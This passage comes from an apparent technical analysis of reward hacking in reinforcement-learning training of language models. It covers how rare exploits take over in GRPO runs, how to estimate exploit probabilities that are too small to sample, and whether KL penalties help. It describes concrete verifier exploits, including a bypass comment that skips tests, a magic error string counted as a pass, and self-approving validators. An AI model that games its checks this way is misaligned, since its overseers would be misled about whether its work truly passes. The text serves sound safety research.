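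In the slow case, training first makes decent answers dominant. The remaining poor answers pull the average reward below 0.9, so decent answers still have a positive advantage and keep growing, while the exploit is too rare for its probability to change much. The exploit then gains on the decent answers only if it is at least four times as common as the poor ones. A rare exploit that scores only slightly better can therefore stay rare for a long time once the policy is good at its task. Mei and Osband's modified update removes this trap by suppressing the contribution of below-average outputs. However, their bound on the escape time still has the starting probability of everything except the dominant behaviour in its denominator, so a rare exploit would still grow slowly.

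### Six planted words

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) measured takeover times directly by planting exploits with countable starting rates. The policy was Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small language model. Its reward was a weighted average of a visible part for following the prompt and a hidden part for including a particular word that the prompt never mentioned as a target. Each run lasted 100 steps with a batch size of 128.

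The first experiment used a prompt for a story about an ancient forest and rewarded a different word in each of six runs. The last three columns of the table below are predictions from the two-behaviour model, with each law scaled to match "midnight".

| Word | Starting rate | Steps to 50% | Plain gradient | Normalized, large groups | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 | – | – | – |
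| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 56 | 33 | 23 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 83 | 41 | 25 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 165 | 58 | 28 |

No single law fits all the words. The logarithmic law is right for "forgotten" but predicts that "Tuesday" takes over by step 28, which is far too early. For the three rarest words, the results mostly lie between the 1/√p₀ and 1/p₀ predictions. If Prime Intellect used its default update, which does not normalize, the 1/p₀ law applies, and rarity slowed growth less than that law predicts. An optimizer such as Adam, which takes larger steps when recent gradients have been small, could have that effect.

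Prime Intellect reports that above a rate of about 1%, each doubling of the rate brings takeover three to five steps earlier, and that below 1% the relationship flattens. Only "ocean" and "copper", which are one step apart, fit that flattening. If the three-to-five-step rule extended down to the rate of "Tuesday", "Tuesday" would have taken over by step 35 at the latest, so each halving of the rate seems to delay takeover more below 1% than above it.

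These comparisons rest on very few hits. All six starting rates match whole numbers out of 640, which suggests that Prime Intellect sampled 640 stories and found "Tuesday" in one, "copper" in two and "ocean" in three. One hit in 640 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.004% to 0.9%, so the order of the three rarest words is uncertain. More samples and repeated runs would help, and Prime Intellect says such an experiment costs $0.64 and takes 30 minutes.

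### The effect of the visible task

A second set of runs kept the hidden word fixed as "silver" and varied the visible task. The prompts asked for short texts with constraints that a program could check, such as exactly five sentences, no commas and no capital letters. Prime Intellect kept the prompts and the hidden incentive the same and changed how the checks counted towards the reward.

| How the checks counted | Visible reward during training | Steps until half the outputs contained "silver" |
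|---|---|---|
| Every check must pass | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Passing any one check is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all checks | Rises from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | Rises from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The exploit spread fastest when the task was either hopeless or already complete, so that the visible reward could not improve. The prompts were identical, so "silver" should have had the same starting rate each time. Its takeover time still varied by a factor of two, so the starting rate alone does not determine when the exploit takes over.

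Prime Intellect explains this as competition for a limited amount of gradient. Adding two rewards together doesn't by itself make them compete, because their expected gradients also add. Normalization could make them compete. Suppose "silver" adds 0.2 to one reward in a group of 16. If the rewards are otherwise equal, that rollout gets an advantage of 3.87. If the visible scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, it gets only about 0.9 on average. Without normalization, the competition would have to come from something else, such as noise or conflicting changes to the same weights.

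Prime Intellect tried to block the exploit by adding a rule against words containing the letter "v", such as "silver", but this made matters worse. The rule also excluded so many ordinary words that the visible reward soon stopped rising, and the policy adopted "silver" anyway.

Warnings in the prompt did not work well either. The 1B model reached takeover in 64 steps with no extra instruction, 41 when told not to write about metals or metallic colours, and 51 when allowed to optimize for any scoring pattern. The 3B model took 66 steps with no extra instruction and 53 with the ban on metals, but with permission it did not reach takeover within 100 steps. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals makes "silver" more likely even when the prompt prohibits them. Sampling the starting policy under each prompt would test this explanation. If it is right, "silver" should appear more often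 under the ban before any training.

The takeovers were also abrupt. "Silver" stayed near zero, then rose to about half of the outputs in roughly 20 steps. The two-behaviour model shows the same pattern. Under the plain gradient, an exploit that starts at 0.16% spends about 89% of its takeover time below 1.6%. The variance of the hidden reward within groups peaked within two steps of takeover, but this is not separate evidence about the mechanism, because the variance of any yes-or-no reward is greatest when half the outputs earn it.

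### Spillover to other words

Rewarding "Tuesday" also changed the rest of the story. Nine other words that Prime Intellect was tracking shifted by more than five percentage points. "Iron" rose by 20 points, "seven" by 12, "river" and "whisper" by 10, "ocean" by 8, and "midnight" and "sword" by 7, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. Prime Intellect thinks the model switched to a more concrete kind of adventure story because "Tuesday" does not belong in a fairy tale. Rewarding "copper", which fits into a forest story as a key or the colour of a leaf, changed almost nothing else.

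GRPO reinforces every token of a successful rollout, so whatever usually accompanies an exploit also becomes more common. This can make other exploits easier to reach. "Ocean" was a rare exploit in the run that rewarded it, with a starting rate of 0.47%. The "Tuesday" run did not reward "ocean", but an increase of eight percentage points in its rate would have made it about 18 times as common.

### Whether any exploit is too rare

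From these runs, Prime Intellect concludes that there is "no rarity floor" for exploits, and that any exploit with a nonzero probability is on its way to being amplified. The warning is sound for exploits at rates like these. It would have been wrong to dismiss "Tuesday" because it appeared in one sample out of 640.

But the run never had to find an unlikely exploit, because it was large enough to sample "Tuesday" repeatedly at its starting rate. Prime Intellect's *Advanced Configurations*, the reference for its hosted service, defines batch size as the number of rollouts per training batch, so 100 steps of 128 make 12,800 rollouts. "Tuesday" would have appeared about 20 times, or once every five steps, without any growth. For its self-hosted trainer, Prime Intellect defines batch size as the number of tasks, each with several rollouts, which would mean even more hits.

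A rate of 0.16% corresponds to about 6.5 nats, whereas the 133-token string from Kwa and colleagues' search came to about 1,340 nats. In the idealized model, every exploit with a positive probability eventually takes over, as Prime Intellect says. But an exploit at 100 nats has a probability of about 4 × 10^−44, so under the 1/p₀ law it would need more than 10^40 times as long as "Tuesday" to take over.

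The number of rollouts in a run, N, sets a practical limit on how improbable an exploit it can find. The expected number of hits drops below one when the exploit's negative log-probability exceeds the natural logarithm of N, which is about 9.5 nats for 12,800 rollouts, 10.8 for 50,000 and 20.7 for a billion. Making a run 20,000 times larger raises this limit by only about ten nats, while adversarial strings often have negative log-probabilities of hundreds of nats. Changes elsewhere in the policy would have to make these strings more probable, as happened on a small scale for "ocean" in the "Tuesday" run.

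Even when the policy samples an exploit, the exploit may not spread before the run ends. EleutherAI found that Qwen models learned exploits slowly without a prompt to look for hacks. Learning stayed slow when it tried second attempts with feedback, different mixtures of exploits and different training settings.

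## Estimating exploit probabilities too small to sample

When an exploit never appears in samples from the starting policy, the analyst can still easily compute the log-probability of the string that the search found. But this number can differ from the exploit's log-probability by tens or hundreds of nats.

### Why one string's log-probability misleads

A training run only needs to produce some member of the exploit class, not that exact string. One verifier that EleutherAI built skips every test if the submitted code contains the text BYPASS_VERIFICATION_CHECK, even in a comment. Suppose a particular program has a surprisal of 100 nats and the comment adds 12 (both figures are made up). The full string then has a surprisal of 112 nats, and no run could find it. But the comment works in any program, so the class has a surprisal of only about 12 nats, and a member of it would turn up about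 once in 160,000 rollouts.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the right reasoning can make an unlikely answer likely. If r is the reasoning and y the answer to prompt x, then

π₀(y | x) = Σᵣ π₀(r | x) · π₀(y | x, r)

Suppose an exploit has a negative log-probability of 40 nats when it comes straight after the prompt. If one rollout in 1,000 contains reasoning about how the checker works, and a tenth of those rollouts then contain the exploit, the exploit's overall probability is at least one in 10,000, or about 9.2 nats.

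Researchers have used the probability of a single string as a stand-in anyway, because better estimates take a lot of compute. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts how a model will behave over far more queries than anyone can test. The method needs the probability of a harmful reply to each test query, but Jones, Tong and colleagues used the probability of one handwritten reply instead, as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out.

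Estimating a string's surprisal (its negative log-probability) from its length can also make the string look rarer than it is. The earlier figure of about 20,000 nats for a 2,048-token string assumes 10 nats per token, but language models tend to continue a repetition once it has started. If a repeated ten-token fragment has a surprisal of 10 nats per token the first time and 0.05 nats per token after that, the whole string has a surprisal of only about 200 nats. That is still far too improbable to sample, but a loop of ordinary words would have a much lower surprisal the first time through. Surprisal may not fall this fast in practice, so the analyst has to compute it token by token.

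### Importance sampling

To estimate the probability of a whole class, the analyst can sample from a different model that exploits often and then correct for the difference. This is importance sampling, and the second model's distribution, q, is the proposal. Let E(y) be 1 if output y is an exploit and 0 if it isn't. Leaving out the prompt,

P(exploit) = Σ_y π₀(y) E(y) = Σ_y q(y) · [π₀(y)/q(y)] · E(y) ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ E(yᵢ) · π₀(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

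where y₁ to y_k are samples from q. The ratio π₀(y)/q(y) is the sample's weight.

Suppose the exploit has a probability of one in a million under the starting policy and one in two under q, and the different versions of the exploit have the same relative probabilities under both. Every exploit sampled from q then has a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or 0.000002. A thousand samples from q contain about 500 exploits, so the estimate is about 500 × 0.000002 / 1,000, or one in a million. Sampling directly from the starting policy would take about a million samples to produce one exploit.

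The estimate is unbiased (right on average over many repetitions) as long as q can produce every exploit that the starting policy can. In practice, though, a single estimate is usually too low. Suppose sloppy code can also trigger the flaw, and does so in one output in 10,000 under the starting policy but only one in 100,000 under q. The exploit's true probability is then about 0.0001. A thousand samples from q have only a 1% chance of including such an output, so 99 times out of 100 the analyst gets an estimate of about one in a million, which is a hundred times too low. In the remaining case, a single sample with a weight of 10 raises the estimate to about 0.01, which is a hundred times too high.

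Drawing half of the samples from the starting policy, and using the resulting mixture as q, keeps every weight below 2, which prevents the largest overestimates. It does little to correct the underestimates, because a thousand samples would still have only about a 5% chance of including the sloppy route.

Importance sampling works well when the proposal stays close to the model under study. Angell and colleagues made chat models less safe by steering them, which means adding a vector to their internal activations. The vector was the difference between the average activations on harmful and safe examples. To stay close to the original model, they mixed its next-token probabilities with the steered model's, or let the original model take over after the first few tokens. An automatic search chose the amount of each. Across 313 harmful requests and five models, the estimates mostly agreed with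 those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Five hundred samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The same procedure should work for exploits if the analyst steers towards them instead of towards harmful replies.

However, Angell and colleagues could check their estimates only against 10,000 plain samples per request, and they left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful reply, so nobody knows how accurate the smallest estimates are. One request to Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimate of 5.0 × 10⁻¹². Another wording of the same request had an estimate of 0.0015, about 300 million times higher. Some of that gap may be because the first estimate missed a route to a harmful reply.

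Even so, rewording often changed the estimates by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate from one prompt does not reliably apply to a whole run. A few prompts can account for nearly all occurrences of an exploit. If an exploit has a rate of one in 1,000 on one prompt in a thousand and one in a billion on the rest, its average rate is about one in a million. A test on 20 random prompts would include no high-rate prompt 98% of the time. Jones and colleagues base their forecasts on the largest probabilities in the test set, which suits such uneven rates.

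### Reasoning interpolation

In 2026, EleutherAI tried importance sampling on exploits of coding verifiers. It assumed that when exploits are rare, a reasoning model most likely reaches one by first reasoning about how to exploit the problem. It therefore needed reasoning that led to exploits but still looked natural to the model under study, the subject model. Its method, reasoning interpolation, has four steps:

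1. EleutherAI fine-tunes a copy of the subject model, called the donor, on coding questions followed directly by exploitative solutions, with no reasoning in between.
2. The donor solves problems with reasoning. In EleutherAI's experiment it still exploited the verifier about 34% of the time, and its reasoning generally showed that it meant to.
3. The first few words of the donor's reasoning become the start of the subject model's reasoning.
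4. The subject model continues from there and writes a solution, which the verifier checks.

The subject model writes everything after the prefix, so only the prefix needs a weight, which is its probability under the subject model divided by its probability under the donor. Fine-tuning did not directly train the donor's reasoning, so EleutherAI hoped the reasoning would stay natural to the subject model.

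It compared the donor's prefixes with prefixes from a fine-tuned Qwen model and from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which it prompted to write reasoning that led to the exploit. The log-probabilities below are the subject model's at the first checkpoint, in nats.

| Source of the prefix | Log-probability, 5 words | Exploit rate, 5 words | Log-probability, 100 words | Exploit rate, 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
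| Donor copy of the subject model | −15.8 | 4.1% | −145.9 | 18.6% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | −44.5 | 3.8% | −264.9 | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −28.8 | 0.5% | −327.9 | 0.9% |

The donor's prefixes were the most natural and led to the most exploits. Longer prefixes produced exploits more often, but the subject model was much less likely to write those prefixes itself.

The subject model was GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. EleutherAI generated about 1,200 coding problems, again with 26 types of exploit. Each problem had a verifier open to only one type, and the question included a hint about the verifier's flaw. EleutherAI fine-tuned the subject model on 14 types and tested it on ten others. In one test type, the verifier counts the text "ERROR_CODE_42" as a passed test. In another, the submission supplies its own validator, which can approve everything. Two of the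 ten types often arose from poor code alone, so EleutherAI left them out of its main analyses.

EleutherAI saved checkpoints during the fine-tuning and measured the exploit rate at each one by plain sampling. It sampled 64 solutions per problem at the first five checkpoints in the table and three at the others. The last column is the estimate divided by the measured rate.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate | Estimate ÷ measured |
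|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.00001 |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ | 0.017 |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ | 0.00001 |
| 25 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.011 | 0.028 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.18 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 | 2.5 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 | 1.8 |

(EleutherAI prints ratios ten times smaller for checkpoints 6 and 25, which don't match its own estimates and measured rates.)

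The early estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low. For a run of 50,000 rollouts, the estimate at checkpoint 1 implies 0.00015 expected hits, but the measured rate implies about 15. An analyst who trusted the estimate would have dismissed an exploit that the run was almost certain to sample. Plain sampling did better here, although it found only two exploits in about 10,000 attempts.

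The estimates were also very noisy. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell by a factor of 1,000 while the measured rate rose. The early estimates were typically based on one to ten successful exploits with very unequal weights. Three of the later estimates were above 1, which is impossible for a probability.

Results were somewhat better for four more complicated exploit types, which plain sampling did not find until checkpoint 25. At that checkpoint, the estimate was 8.1 × 10⁻⁴ and the measured rate was 9.9 × 10⁻⁴. These exploits may depend more on the deliberate reasoning that the prefixes supplied. But the estimates for all types moved closer to the measured rates around the same checkpoint, so EleutherAI doesn't claim that these four are a special case.

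### The trend as a warning

The estimates were poor, but their trend might still show which exploits would later become common. EleutherAI fitted a line to each exploit type's estimates over the first two or three checkpoints and used the slope to predict whether the exploit rate would ever pass 10%. It scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case that passed 10% gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

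For predicting a trend, reasoning interpolation had an AUC of 0.90 at the earlier cutoff and 1.00 at the later one. At the later cutoff, prefixes from the Qwen donor had an AUC of 0.82, and those from Claude had 0.52. The log-probability of example exploits placed straight after the prompt, with no reasoning, was the simplest measure and had an AUC of 0.45, no better than guessing.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because eight of the ten negative cases came from models trained on unrelated material. For those cases, the method only had to distinguish a model trained to exploit from models that were not. The six positive cases and the other two negatives came from the exploit-trained model, so only 12 of the 60 positive-negative pairs compare exploit types within the same training run, which is the comparison an analyst needs.

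It is also unclear how far the subject model had to generalize. EleutherAI states that the training and test exploits did not overlap, but also that the fine-tuning used the 611 problems of the test split. If the second statement is right, the subject model had seen the test exploits during training.

The training method matters even more. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate given examples, so it never has to find an exploit by sampling. EleutherAI used fine-tuning partly because it made experiments cheaper and the learning curve more predictable, and its separate attempts with reinforcement learning had not produced high rates of hacking. The AUC therefore shows that the trend can track exploits already spreading through fine-tuning, but not that it can predict which exploits reinforcement learning will discover. The donor also needs example exploits to train on, so the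 method can monitor only the types on the analyst's list.

### Exploits that happen by accident

The most useful finding explains why the early estimates were so low. EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind exploits from plain sampling for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass":

| Checkpoint | Share with no such word | Median position of the first such word | Exploits searched |
|---|---|---|---|
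| 6 | 75% | 98.9% of the way through | 4 |
| 15 | 62.5% | 74.0% | 56 |
| 44 | 16.7% | 41.0% | 192 |

Most of the early exploits came after ordinary reasoning that happened to end in code with the right flaw. The donor's prefixes started with exploit-related reasoning, so they mostly missed these exploits, much as the proposal in the numerical example missed the sloppy code.

This evidence is limited because checkpoint 6 had only four exploits and a word search can miss deliberate reasoning that uses other words, such as a plan to "add the string the checker looks for". If the searched exploits are representative, though, the measured rates allow a rough comparison. Between checkpoints 15 and 44, the rate of exploits without these words rose about fourfold, from 0.28% to 1.1% of solutions, while the rate of exploits with them rose more than thirtyfold, from 0.17% to 5.5%. Deliberate exploits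 therefore accounted for most of the growth, even though accidental ones were more common at checkpoint 15.

A reinforcement learning update rewards an accidental exploit as much as a deliberate one. An analyst who looks only for signs of intent can therefore judge a policy safe when it already exploits the verifier often enough for training to reinforce the behaviour. The resulting estimate may be reasonably accurate for deliberate exploits but far too low for the total probability of the exploit, whether deliberate or accidental.

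Plain sampling is a good complement because accidental exploits occur in the policy's ordinary output. The analyst should run the vulnerable verifier and a stricter one on every sample and count the solutions that pass only the vulnerable one, regardless of what the reasoning contains. If there are none, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the combined rate of deliberate and accidental exploits. The analyst can also build a second proposal for accidental exploits, for example by steering the policy towards careless code, although EleutherAI did not test this.

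### Lower bounds

Estimating a lower bound on the probability avoids some of the noise of importance sampling. Chowdhury, Schwettman and Steinhardt, at the research lab Transluce, developed one such bound, the propensity bound (PRBO). Like importance sampling, it uses samples from a proposal that shows the behaviour more often than the original model. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) explains that each sample gets a score for how well it fits the behaviour, plus a correction for how likely it is under the original model relative to the proposal.

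The mathematics is simplest for a yes-or-no exploit and a proposal that produces only exploits. The correction is ln π₀(y) − ln q(y), and its average over samples from q satisfies

E_q[ln π₀(y) − ln q(y)] = ln P(exploit) − KL(q ‖ π₀(· | exploit))

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here measures how far q is from the starting policy's mix of exploits. It is never negative, so the average can't exceed the true log-probability. In the earlier example, the deliberate route had a probability of one in a million and the sloppy route one in 10,000. If q uses only the deliberate route, with its outputs in the same proportions as under the starting policy, the bound is one in a million. If q uses each route half the time, the bound rises to two in 100,000. The bound reaches the true value only when q uses the sloppy route about 99% of the time, as the starting policy's exploits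 do.

Averaging logarithms also makes the bound less sensitive to individual samples. A weight of 10 multiplies an importance-sampling term by 10 but adds only 2.3 to a logarithm. A finite set of samples can still, by chance, give a value that is too high.

According to Transluce's profile on 3Blue1Brown's careers page, *3b1b Talent*, the lab used the bound to train agents that write realistic prompts, and these agents found prompts that led open-weight models to encourage self-harm. The bound helps such a search because it rises as the behaviour becomes more likely, even before the original model produces it in plain samples. An analyst judging whether a training run could reach an exploit would instead keep the run's prompts fixed and search for a better proposal. EleutherAI suggests similarly extending its own method by using reinforcement learning to train a model to write prefixes that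 are natural and likely to lead to exploits.

A simpler lower bound adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct exploits the analyst has found. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the tree of possible continuations for harmful outputs, using the model's internal features to decide which branches to follow first. They prove that their lower bounds never exceed the true probability.

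A lower bound on an exploit's probability can show that training is likely to sample the exploit, but it can't rule that out. If the bound is one in 10,000 and the run has 50,000 rollouts, the analyst should expect at least five hits at the starting policy's rate. If the bound is one in a trillion, the exploit may be that rare, or the search may have missed the main way the policy reaches it.

### Estimating without finding an example

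Wu and Hilton (2024) introduced two gradient-based methods for estimating the probabilities of rare outputs, ITGIS and MHIS, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. EleutherAI discusses both methods but mistakenly credits them to Roger and Grosse. Wu and Hilton used them to estimate how often a small language model would choose a particular next token when its input was random. ITGIS uses gradients to find which input tokens make that choice more likely and samples them more often. MHIS takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and using gradients to propose each change. Both then reweight their samples as in ordinary importance sampling.

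Wu and Hilton tested both methods on models with one, two and four layers, using outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They had measured these probabilities with about 4.3 billion plain samples. With only 65,536 model calls, the methods gave much better estimates than plain sampling. But both methods must find at least one input that produces the rare output, so they can fail in the same way as EleutherAI's prefixes.

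Wu and Hilton also tested QLD, a method that doesn't need an example of an input that produces the rare output. It records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each recording into two parts, and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns n recordings into n² combinations, and QLD counts how many would produce the rare output. The method assumes that the two parts are independent. It was less accurate than ITGIS and MHIS in their tests, but it can give a positive estimate when a search finds nothing.

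Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs, while QLD tended to overestimate them. They proposed a third method, based on multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into stages. If a tenth of the samples pass each of six stages, the event's estimated probability is one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD could do better because it tended to overestimate. An analyst who mainly wants to avoid false negatives might accept a method that overestimates probabilities and produces more false positives.

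These experiments all concern a single next token from a small model, whereas an exploit is usually a whole answer with reasoning before it. The staged approach might carry over to exploits with clear intermediate steps. Suppose one rollout in 100 discusses the test function, one in 50 of those replaces it, and one in ten of the replacements works. The probability of the exploit by this route is then one in 50,000. The analyst could measure each stage by sampling many continuations from rollouts that passed the previous one, and a few thousand samples per stage would give a usable count. This estimate would still omit exploits that skip those stages, including accidental ones.

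## Whether a penalty for leaving the starting policy keeps exploits out

An exploit's probability under the starting policy helps an analyst judge whether a run will sample it. If the run has a KL penalty, the analyst also needs to know whether the exploit's extra reward outweighs the penalty for making it common. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), software usually applies the reward model's score once, to the finished answer, and the penalty at every token. The penalty is proportional to how far the token's log-probability has risen above its value under the starting policy. A long string of improbable tokens therefore accumulates a penalty at each token but receives only one reward score.

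### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, a run with a KL penalty tries to maximize

Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

where r(y) is the reward for output y. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) finds the maximum with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which keeps the probabilities adding up to one. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

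r(y) − β(ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

and solving for π(y) gives the optimal policy:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Under the optimal policy, each output's probability is its probability under the starting policy, π₀(y), times exp(r(y)/β), divided by Z. The factor exp(r(y)/β) grows exponentially with the output's reward r(y), and Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs.

Now take an exploit class with starting probability p, and suppose that its members all score Δ more than every other output. Its share of the optimal policy is

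P*(exploit) = p · exp(Δ/β) / [p · exp(Δ/β) + 1 − p]

This exceeds one half when Δ/β > ln((1 − p)/p), which for a rare exploit is almost the same as

Δ/β > ln(1/p)

The right-hand side is the exploit's surprisal in nats, so a reward gap of Δ can offset a surprisal of up to Δ/β nats. The exploit's share of the optimal policy rises sharply around this threshold. With β = 0.1 and a starting probability of one in a million (13.8 nats), an exploit that leads by 1 point makes up about 2% of the optimal policy, and one that leads by 1.5 points makes up 77%.

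Honest answers vary in score, and the optimal policy also favours the rare but excellent ones. Suppose some honest answers score 5 points above average and have a surprisal of 20 nats. With a beta of 0.1, their extra reward offsets 50 nats of surprisal, which puts them 30 nats ahead of average answers. The exploit has to beat these answers too, so comparing it only with the average answer overstates how much probability the optimal policy gives it.

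### A worked example

TOMPA's permutation replies scored an average of 26.3 points higher than GPT-5's answers on the Llama reward model. The hypothetical example below uses that gap. It assumes that a 20-token trigger could score as high as TOMPA's long replies, which nobody has shown, and its surprisals are invented because Zhang and colleagues did not report any.

With a beta of 0.1, the gap makes up for 263 nats. A 20-token trigger at 12 nats per token has a surprisal of 240 nats, so it is inside the optimum. In fact it dominates, because the remaining 23 nats make it about ten billion times as probable as all ordinary answers together. A string of 2,048 tokens at 10 nats each has a surprisal of 20,480 nats and is far outside. A smaller beta changes the second result:

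| Beta | Surprisal that a 26.3-point gap makes up for | 240-nat trigger | 20,480-nat string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 263 nats | Inside | Outside |
| 0.01 | 2,630 nats | Inside | Outside |
| 0.001 | 26,300 nats | Inside | Inside |
| 0 | No limit | Inside | Inside |

The gap also depends on the prompt. On a prompt for a story about a girl and her dog, the gibberish beat GPT-5's reply by 13.12 points. At a beta of 0.1, that offsets only 131 nats, so the 240-nat trigger would be outside the optimum for that prompt.

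### Why the optimum and the run can disagree

The optimal policy uses the 240-nat trigger, but the starting policy produces it with probability about 10⁻¹⁰⁴, so no run would sample it at that rate. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that any policy falls short of the best possible value of the objective by exactly β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. If ordinary answers all score the same, a run that never finds the trigger falls short by about 2.3 points, which is the 26.3-point gap minus 24 points of penalty. Rewards would level off and training would look finished, with nothing in the run's data to reveal the loss.

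*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) draws 8,192 answers per prompt from the starting policy and reweights them by the exponential of their reward. This approximation automatically leaves out any exploit missing from the sample, however high its reward would have been. An analyst could reweight audit samples in the same way to see which of the outputs that the starting policy already writes would dominate at the planned beta.

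The formula and the sampling limit, about ln N nats for a run of N rollouts, together show when the penalty can make a difference. The penalty keeps an exploit from dominating only if the surprisal is above Δ/β. For it to block anything that the run could sample at its starting rate, Δ/β must be smaller than ln N, so

β > Δ / ln N

With a 26.3-point gap and 50,000 rollouts, beta would have to exceed 2.4 to keep out an exploit common enough for the run to find. Wong and colleagues' coding runs had a 3-point bonus for passing the tests and 102,400 rollouts, so beta would have had to exceed 0.26 on raw rewards. They used 0.001, which would not have kept out any such exploit.

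The penalty works best against exploits that are common but earn only slightly more reward than other behavior. If an exploit appears in 1% of the starting policy's rollouts and scores 0.1 points higher than the rest, a beta of 0.1 limits it to about 2.7% of the optimal policy's rollouts. Without the penalty, training would eventually make the exploit appear in nearly all rollouts.

### Normalized rewards and recipes without a penalty

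These calculations use raw rewards, but GRPO divides each reward by its group's standard deviation, σ, before subtracting the penalty. Dividing the reward by σ has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying beta by σ. A nominal beta of 0.1 acts like 0.2 when σ is 2 and like 0.01 when σ is 0.1. The effective penalty therefore differs between prompts and changes during training, even if the nominal beta stays fixed.

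The exploit itself also raises σ. If one rollout in a group of 16 exploits and the other fifteen tie, the exploit leads them by 16/√15, or about 4.1 standard deviations, whatever the raw gap. (Its advantage is 3.87 because GRPO measures that from the group's mean, which includes the exploit.) With a beta of 0.1, a lead of 4.1 offsets only 41 nats, so the 240-nat trigger would no longer dominate, even if the policy somehow began to write it. Normalization helps an exploit with a raw lead of only 0.05, which would offset half a nat before normalization but can offset 41 after it. Applying the threshold to raw scores could therefore overestimate the threat from exploits with large raw leads and underestimate the threat from those with small ones.

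Many recipes have no penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the original GRPO included a KL penalty but that some recent work omits it, citing the reports on the GLM-4.5 and Olmo language models. With beta at zero, the optimum contains only the highest-scoring outputs, however improbable they were at the start. The run is then limited by what it samples and how its updates spread, not by the formula.

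Removing the penalty does not by itself lead a run to an exploit. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes seven failed attempts to get a half-billion-parameter Qwen model to adopt an exploit through GRPO, one of them without a KL penalty. In some runs, the model used the exploit during training but had stopped by the final checkpoint. This evidence is weak because it comes from one small model and a game with only 156 allowed words.

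### Experiments with stronger penalties

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the penalty in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained a Llama-3.1-8B policy against a judge model that scored answers from 0 to 9, and checked the results with a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, whose scores served as the true reward. They set the penalty's weight, beta, to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and the stronger judge's scores showed similar reward hacking at every setting. They left the penalty out of their other runs because it had not improved performance.

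This result is unsurprising given the threshold. Liu and colleagues used GRPO with groups of eight, in which an exploit leads by about two to three standard deviations if the other scores tie. Even the largest beta would then allow exploits with a surprisal of 20 to 30 nats, but ten million rollouts at the starting policy's rates would only sample outputs with a surprisal of up to about 16 nats. This comparison is rough, because if ordinary answers vary a lot in score, the exploit's lead is smaller and the penalty has more effect.

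Stronger penalties can help. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (2025) compared training methods on summarization and on helpful answers, and tuned each for the best score from a separate evaluator. Two standard methods needed strong KL regularization to avoid reward hacking: REINFORCE, a simple form of on-policy reinforcement learning, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse answers. But a beta large enough to block a one-in-a-million exploit with a given lead also blocks an equally rare good answer with the same lead.

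### Catastrophic Goodhart

The formula for the optimal policy holds only if Z is finite. Kwa and colleagues studied heavy-tailed rewards, where very high rewards are rare but not exponentially rare. More exactly, e^(ax) · F̄(x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive a, where F̄(x) is the probability that the starting policy's reward exceeds x. Z is then infinite for every beta, and no optimal policy exists.

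Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then have an average proxy reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the starting policy as small as one likes. The proof constructs such a policy:

1. Shift the rewards so that the starting policy averages zero, and choose a target c and a much larger threshold t.
2. Raise the total probability of outputs that score above t to c/t, and scale down all other outputs to make room.
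3. The high-scoring outputs now contribute more than (c/t) · t = c to the average reward. Scaling down the rest costs almost nothing when t is large, so the average comes to at least about c.
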